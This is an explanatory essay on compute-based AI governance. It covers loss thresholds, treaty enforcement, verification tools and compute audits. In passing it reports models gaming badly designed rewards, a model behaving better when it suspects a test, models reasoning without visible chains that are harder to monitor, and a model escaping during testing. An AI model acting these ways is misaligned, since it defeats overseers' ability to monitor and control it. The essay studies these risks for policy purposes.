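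Other measures of ability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis METR offered on 5 December, that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens, which affects their test scores but not their loss. Whether or not this is correct, a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write loss into a rule.

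### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December in a reply to Pachocki that argued against using loss alone as a limit. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and supports shared measures. His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and he uses OpenAI's models to illustrate this. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, a combined scale like that of Ho and colleagues.

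| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The gain is large compared with the roughly 16 points between Claude Fable 5, from June, and Anthropic's best unreleased model in November. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 in Anthropic's units, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on ability but no upper bound.

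Kaplan also thinks loss is too easy to manipulate. A developer could change how it winds down the learning rate at the end of training, or train partly for something other than predicting the next token, to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. This would barely hurt the company, because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. Making a model score badly on a general capability index, however, would mean either selling a worse product or lying about it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It might be highly capable, but its loss is infinite because it gives any token with a Z a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to distinguish from honest changes in method.

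His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its developers want. In automated audits of four recent models that went through post-training together, the bigger ones misbehaved less. On a scale where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67.

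Four models from one company are not much evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect a test, so its good score may partly reflect better behavior when it suspects one. On the other side, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. This is a serious objection. Kaplan concedes it but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. He may be right, though a company about to train a bigger model has an obvious interest in believing that.

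Larsen and colleagues take these problems seriously but still favour a loss limit. They argue that the limit is incomplete because it leaves out reinforcement learning, and that companies could add further limits later. But they find it plausible that post-training alone could already turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a general capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination seems better than loss alone, mainly because a company would have to manipulate several unrelated measures at once.

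All of these measures are aimed at preventing accidents. They apply to a handful of companies that would have to measure their models honestly and give outsiders access to them, and they track general ability, which matters most for loss of control. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs a model with one particular ability, and a model could have that ability even if its overall loss is unremarkable. Loss on selected data, such as the viral genomes that Evo 2's developers left out, might be more informative, but anyone who downloads a model can train it on the missing data.

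A loss limit could even make misuse easier. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using fully. Those methods could leak or be stolen, and groups far below the limit could apply them immediately. The most capable models would improve more slowly, but the compute needed to reproduce older ones would keep falling. To prevent that, Larsen and colleagues want developers to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

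## Whom to watch: enforcement targets

A threshold, whether set in operations or loss, determines only which models a rule covers. Whom a government has to deal with to enforce the rule depends on its aim. For a frontier ceiling, it deals with a few AI developers, the data centres they use and the companies that make their chips. Keeping a dangerous ability away from people with little compute means dealing with the owners of small clusters, cloud customers, anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights, and eventually people outside AI.

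### From chip factories to DNA suppliers

The table begins with the targets that suit a ceiling and moves towards those that suit a floor.

| Target | What a government can ask for | Aim it mainly serves | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and their suppliers | Records of who buys each chip | Ceiling | Chips already sold |
| Large data centres | Inspections, power and usage records | Ceiling | Training that no longer needs a large site |
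| Frontier developers | Reports, tests and audits | Ceiling | Models that others can already build |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks by the cloud company | Both | People who own their chips |
| Stored weights | Security against theft | Both | Copies that have already left |
| Access to hosted models | Monitoring, refusals, closed accounts | Floor | Downloaded models |
| Open releases | Tests before publication | Floor | Anything already published |
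| Small clusters and home computers | Registration or monitoring | Floor | Their numbers, and their owners' privacy |
| DNA suppliers and software makers | Screening of orders, faster repairs | Floor | Harms without such a bottleneck, like fraud |

An inspector could cover the first row quickly. In a survey of hardware controls, Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants that could make the more advanced kinds of chip in 2023. Nobody could make a similar list of the world's home computers.

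Screening and repairs work no matter how little compute the attacker needed. Puri suggests that officials work out which materials and datasets each kind of attack requires and guard those, but concedes that finding these weak points is hard and would take cooperation between many industries. Fraud may have no such weak points. Teaching people to recognise AI-generated messages would help a little, but filters struggle because the script for a fraudulent phone call can look much like one for an ordinary sales call.

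### Barnett's regime

In August 2026, Barnett set out what full enforcement of a ceiling would involve, building on MIRI's draft agreement. States would ban training above a compute limit. They would move every cluster above a certain size into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track chip production so that new chips go only to those data centres. They would also restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on better general-purpose training methods or on spreading one training run over distant machines. Each state would enforce these rules at home and let its rivals check.

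Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips and move it to a declared site. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve in writing at the site. To enforce the research limits, governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier.

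The agency running the agreement could change the compute limit or the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would be dangerous, though the change would lapse after 30 days without American and Chinese consent. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a similar agency, which could lower its limit to make up for better algorithms or raise it if developers learned to guarantee that a system was safe.

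Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Three of the five concern dangerous models that somebody has already built or released. The other two are better algorithms and new kinds of AI that need much less compute.

### When one graphics card is enough

As algorithms improve, governments have to lower the compute limit, and small, unmonitored clusters come closer to being able to train a dangerous model. Running at half their peak speed, the 16 H100s that the agreement leaves unmonitored need about four years to reach the original limit, but only 16 months to reach a limit one-third as high. To keep the four-year margin, governments have to cut the size of the permitted cluster to a third as well.

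The table is based on the assumption that a good consumer graphics card performs a fifth as many operations per second as an H100, so the permitted cluster has to shrink 80-fold before it equals one card. The last column gives the date when one card, running at half its peak speed for a year, could train a hypothetical dangerous model that initially needs 10^26 operations.

| Fall in compute needed, per year | Permitted cluster shrinks to one card | One card can train the dangerous model |
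|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.0 years | 9.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |

The middle column gives the date when governments must either start monitoring home computers or accept a smaller margin, and the last column gives the date by which the regime has failed. Barnett writes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

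These dates may be too early, because a graphics card has too little memory for a large model and some of the best training methods help less at small scale. Faster chips would bring the dates forward. The research limits are meant to delay them, and in principle could delay them a lot. If the limits cut the annual gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the permitted cluster would take nearly 11 years to shrink to one card.

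But the limits have to withstand sudden jumps as well as steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. One discovery of that size would use up most of the four-year margin, perhaps before anyone noticed. Barnett adds that rules for human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

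### The cost to everybody else

At first, few private individuals would notice the regime. Hardly anyone owns more than 16 H100s, and a run of 10^22 operations would take 16 of them about a week at full speed, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to start one by accident. The regime would affect universities and companies sooner. A developer that wanted to train in the monitored range would have to show inspectors all its code and data, which might include medical or banking records, though the agreement would forbid inspectors from taking data away.

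As the limit fell, the regime would reach ordinary people. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say it would be wrong to try. This is their best argument for restricting research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Interfering with the work of some tens of thousands of specialists is serious, but much less intrusive than inspecting everyone's computer.

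Even the mild steps that Barnett recommends for now have drawbacks. One step is to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead, which keeps the chips in a few places where governments can count them. A clinic that wanted to keep patient records in the building by running a large model on its own machines might then have to use someone else's machines. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) names this kind of privacy as a benefit of models small enough to run on the user's own device. Such models are also harder for governments to control through compute, largely because they can run on users' own devices.

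In a second survey, on controls that apply while a model is running, Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on people more directly than monitoring training runs. Training records mostly reveal a company's business, whereas query records can reveal a person's illness or debts. Most of the people monitored would also be innocent, since Puri found that ordinary uses of AI need more compute than the crimes in the study. To catch every small misuse of compute, a government would therefore have to learn a great deal about innocent people, and a later government could use the records for other purposes.

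### What the surveys found

Ansari's two surveys, from April and September 2026, each rate 20 mechanisms on a scale from usable now to speculative.

At least eight of the hardware mechanisms are usable now in some form, including cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspections, export controls and the ability to suspend a customer's account. Software that analyses a job's power and network use has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, though only where customers were cooperating. Power use alone is an unreliable sign of training, because a climate simulation can use as much power as a training run.

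A few more mechanisms need engineering but no new science. Cloud companies could check who their large customers are, as banks do. Governments could keep a register of advanced chips. Servers at known locations could estimate where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals, since the replies can't travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million to set up and run a network of these servers for several years.

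The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready. A chip that reliably counted its own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common, or five and a half to eight years in total. In the table above, even threefold progress shrinks the permitted cluster to a single card within four years. Unless the research limits worked well, reliable meters might arrive after small machines had begun to matter.

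Until better verification tools exist, inspectors could do some of the checking. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, suggests in the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and using inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on. Barnett treats disconnecting the chips as a last resort, because people would also lose the use of existing models.

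The September survey looks more encouraging, because large companies already use the basic technology for 15 of its 20 mechanisms commercially. They count the tokens in each request, link requests to accounts, filter answers, restrict what agents may do and shut down deployments. But the rating only means that the technology exists and works for the company's own purposes. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

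Nearly all of this evidence comes from big commercial services, so we can learn little from it about a downloaded model running on someone's own computer. Governments now have reasonable tools for watching large sites and fairly good ones for hosted models. For open-weight models, the last good opportunity to act is before publication.

### Auditing how companies divide their compute

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed auditing how AI companies use their compute. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, for how long, and with what model and data. It would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable and publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures.

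In an invented example, the company starts with 66 per cent of its compute going into capabilities, 19 per cent into serving customers, and 4 per cent each into misuse filters and other research, with the rest idle. Larsen and Dean's slower version cuts capabilities to 20 per cent and raises customers to 51. They estimate very roughly that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, but would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

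Deciding what counts as capabilities work is difficult because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but then the company would have no reason to use compute for safety. Safety research could also use compute that would otherwise serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that makes this shift early on. In the main calculation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that slowing capabilities research isn't the only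 way to free up compute for safety.

The audit is better suited to enforcing the ceiling, as its margin of error shows. Larsen and Dean think that with extra safeguards auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies were under heavy pressure to mislead them. If this means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, the error for OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have been roughly 100,000 H100s. At half their peak speed, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks and 10^23 in about half an hour. The audit could therefore show that a company had slowed down a great deal, but it couldn't rule out a particular large run, and a run at the level that matters for misuse would be far smaller than the margin of error. The audit also doesn't cover people who don't work for an audited company.

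A cap on research compute could still slow the fall of the floor indirectly, because it slows the discovery of new methods. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, worries that if large training runs are merely delayed, unused methods will leak, which is also Larsen and colleagues' concern about a loss limit. Lifland adds that the leading companies could make a sudden jump once the delay ended. If a cap on research compute cut the yearly gain from tenfold to fivefold, a thousandfold fall in the compute needed for some ability would take 4.3 years instead of three. This assumes that outsiders depend on the audited companies for most of their improvements, which may not be true of well-funded rivals in China.

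### One regime for both aims

Since nobody can supervise every small computer, people worried about misuse might do better to rely on frontier models for early warning. Under a combined regime, the largest developers would test each new model for dangerous abilities and report the results to the government before release. They would keep the weights secure and offer only supervised access. During the diffusion lag, before a dangerous ability became cheap to reproduce, others would prepare for it. For example, software makers would fix the flaws the model could find, and DNA suppliers would tighten their screening.

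*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a related case for slowing AI improvement so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The essay addresses loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Mowshowitz notes that the principles Amodei proposed for legislation in November also include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The plan is attractive because it puts most of the burden on a handful of rich companies and doesn't require anyone to know exactly where the capability floor is. It gives people worried about accidents supervision of the newest models, and it gives people worried about misuse time and defences that keep working after the ability has spread.

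To succeed, a defence begun after the warning must be in place before the ability reaches the people one fears. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, a group that has to train its own model with a thousandth of the original compute will take about three years to get there. Software makers can repair many flaws in that time, even allowing for customers who are slow to install the repairs.

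Most attackers, though, will download a model rather than train their own, so for them T ends when somebody publishes a model with the ability. In hacking, the gap between American frontier models and a somewhat weaker Chinese open-weight model was recently a month or two. If the first developer kept its model private for six months before releasing it, and an open version followed two months later, defenders would have eight months. That might be enough time to fix the worst flaws in widely used software, but probably not to get every DNA supplier in the world to screen its orders.

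Theft could eliminate the lag, and defenders might not know that a theft had happened. Barnett thinks that after a catastrophically dangerous model is publicly released, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running it on unmonitored clusters. A combined regime therefore needs strict security for weights and tests of open models before publication. National laws can't impose either requirement on a developer abroad.

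Some defences may also be too slow, however long the lag is. Scher and colleagues, like Heim and Pilz, expect attackers to keep the advantage in some fields, possibly including biology. Even in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a while.

People worried about accidents have a more basic objection, that there is no warning until somebody has built the dangerous model. This may be acceptable when the worry is that a model will help someone with a weapon, because nobody can use a model that is locked away. But a model that might escape is dangerous even during testing, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Barnett also warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so a regime that waits for a clear signal may wait too long.

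The same rules can serve both aims as long as the first model with a new ability is safe to keep and study. Hacking tools best meet this condition at the moment, since the same models that find flaws can help repair them. For pathogens, governments would do better to start screening DNA orders everywhere now, because the first model with a dangerous ability might appear only months before one that anyone can download.
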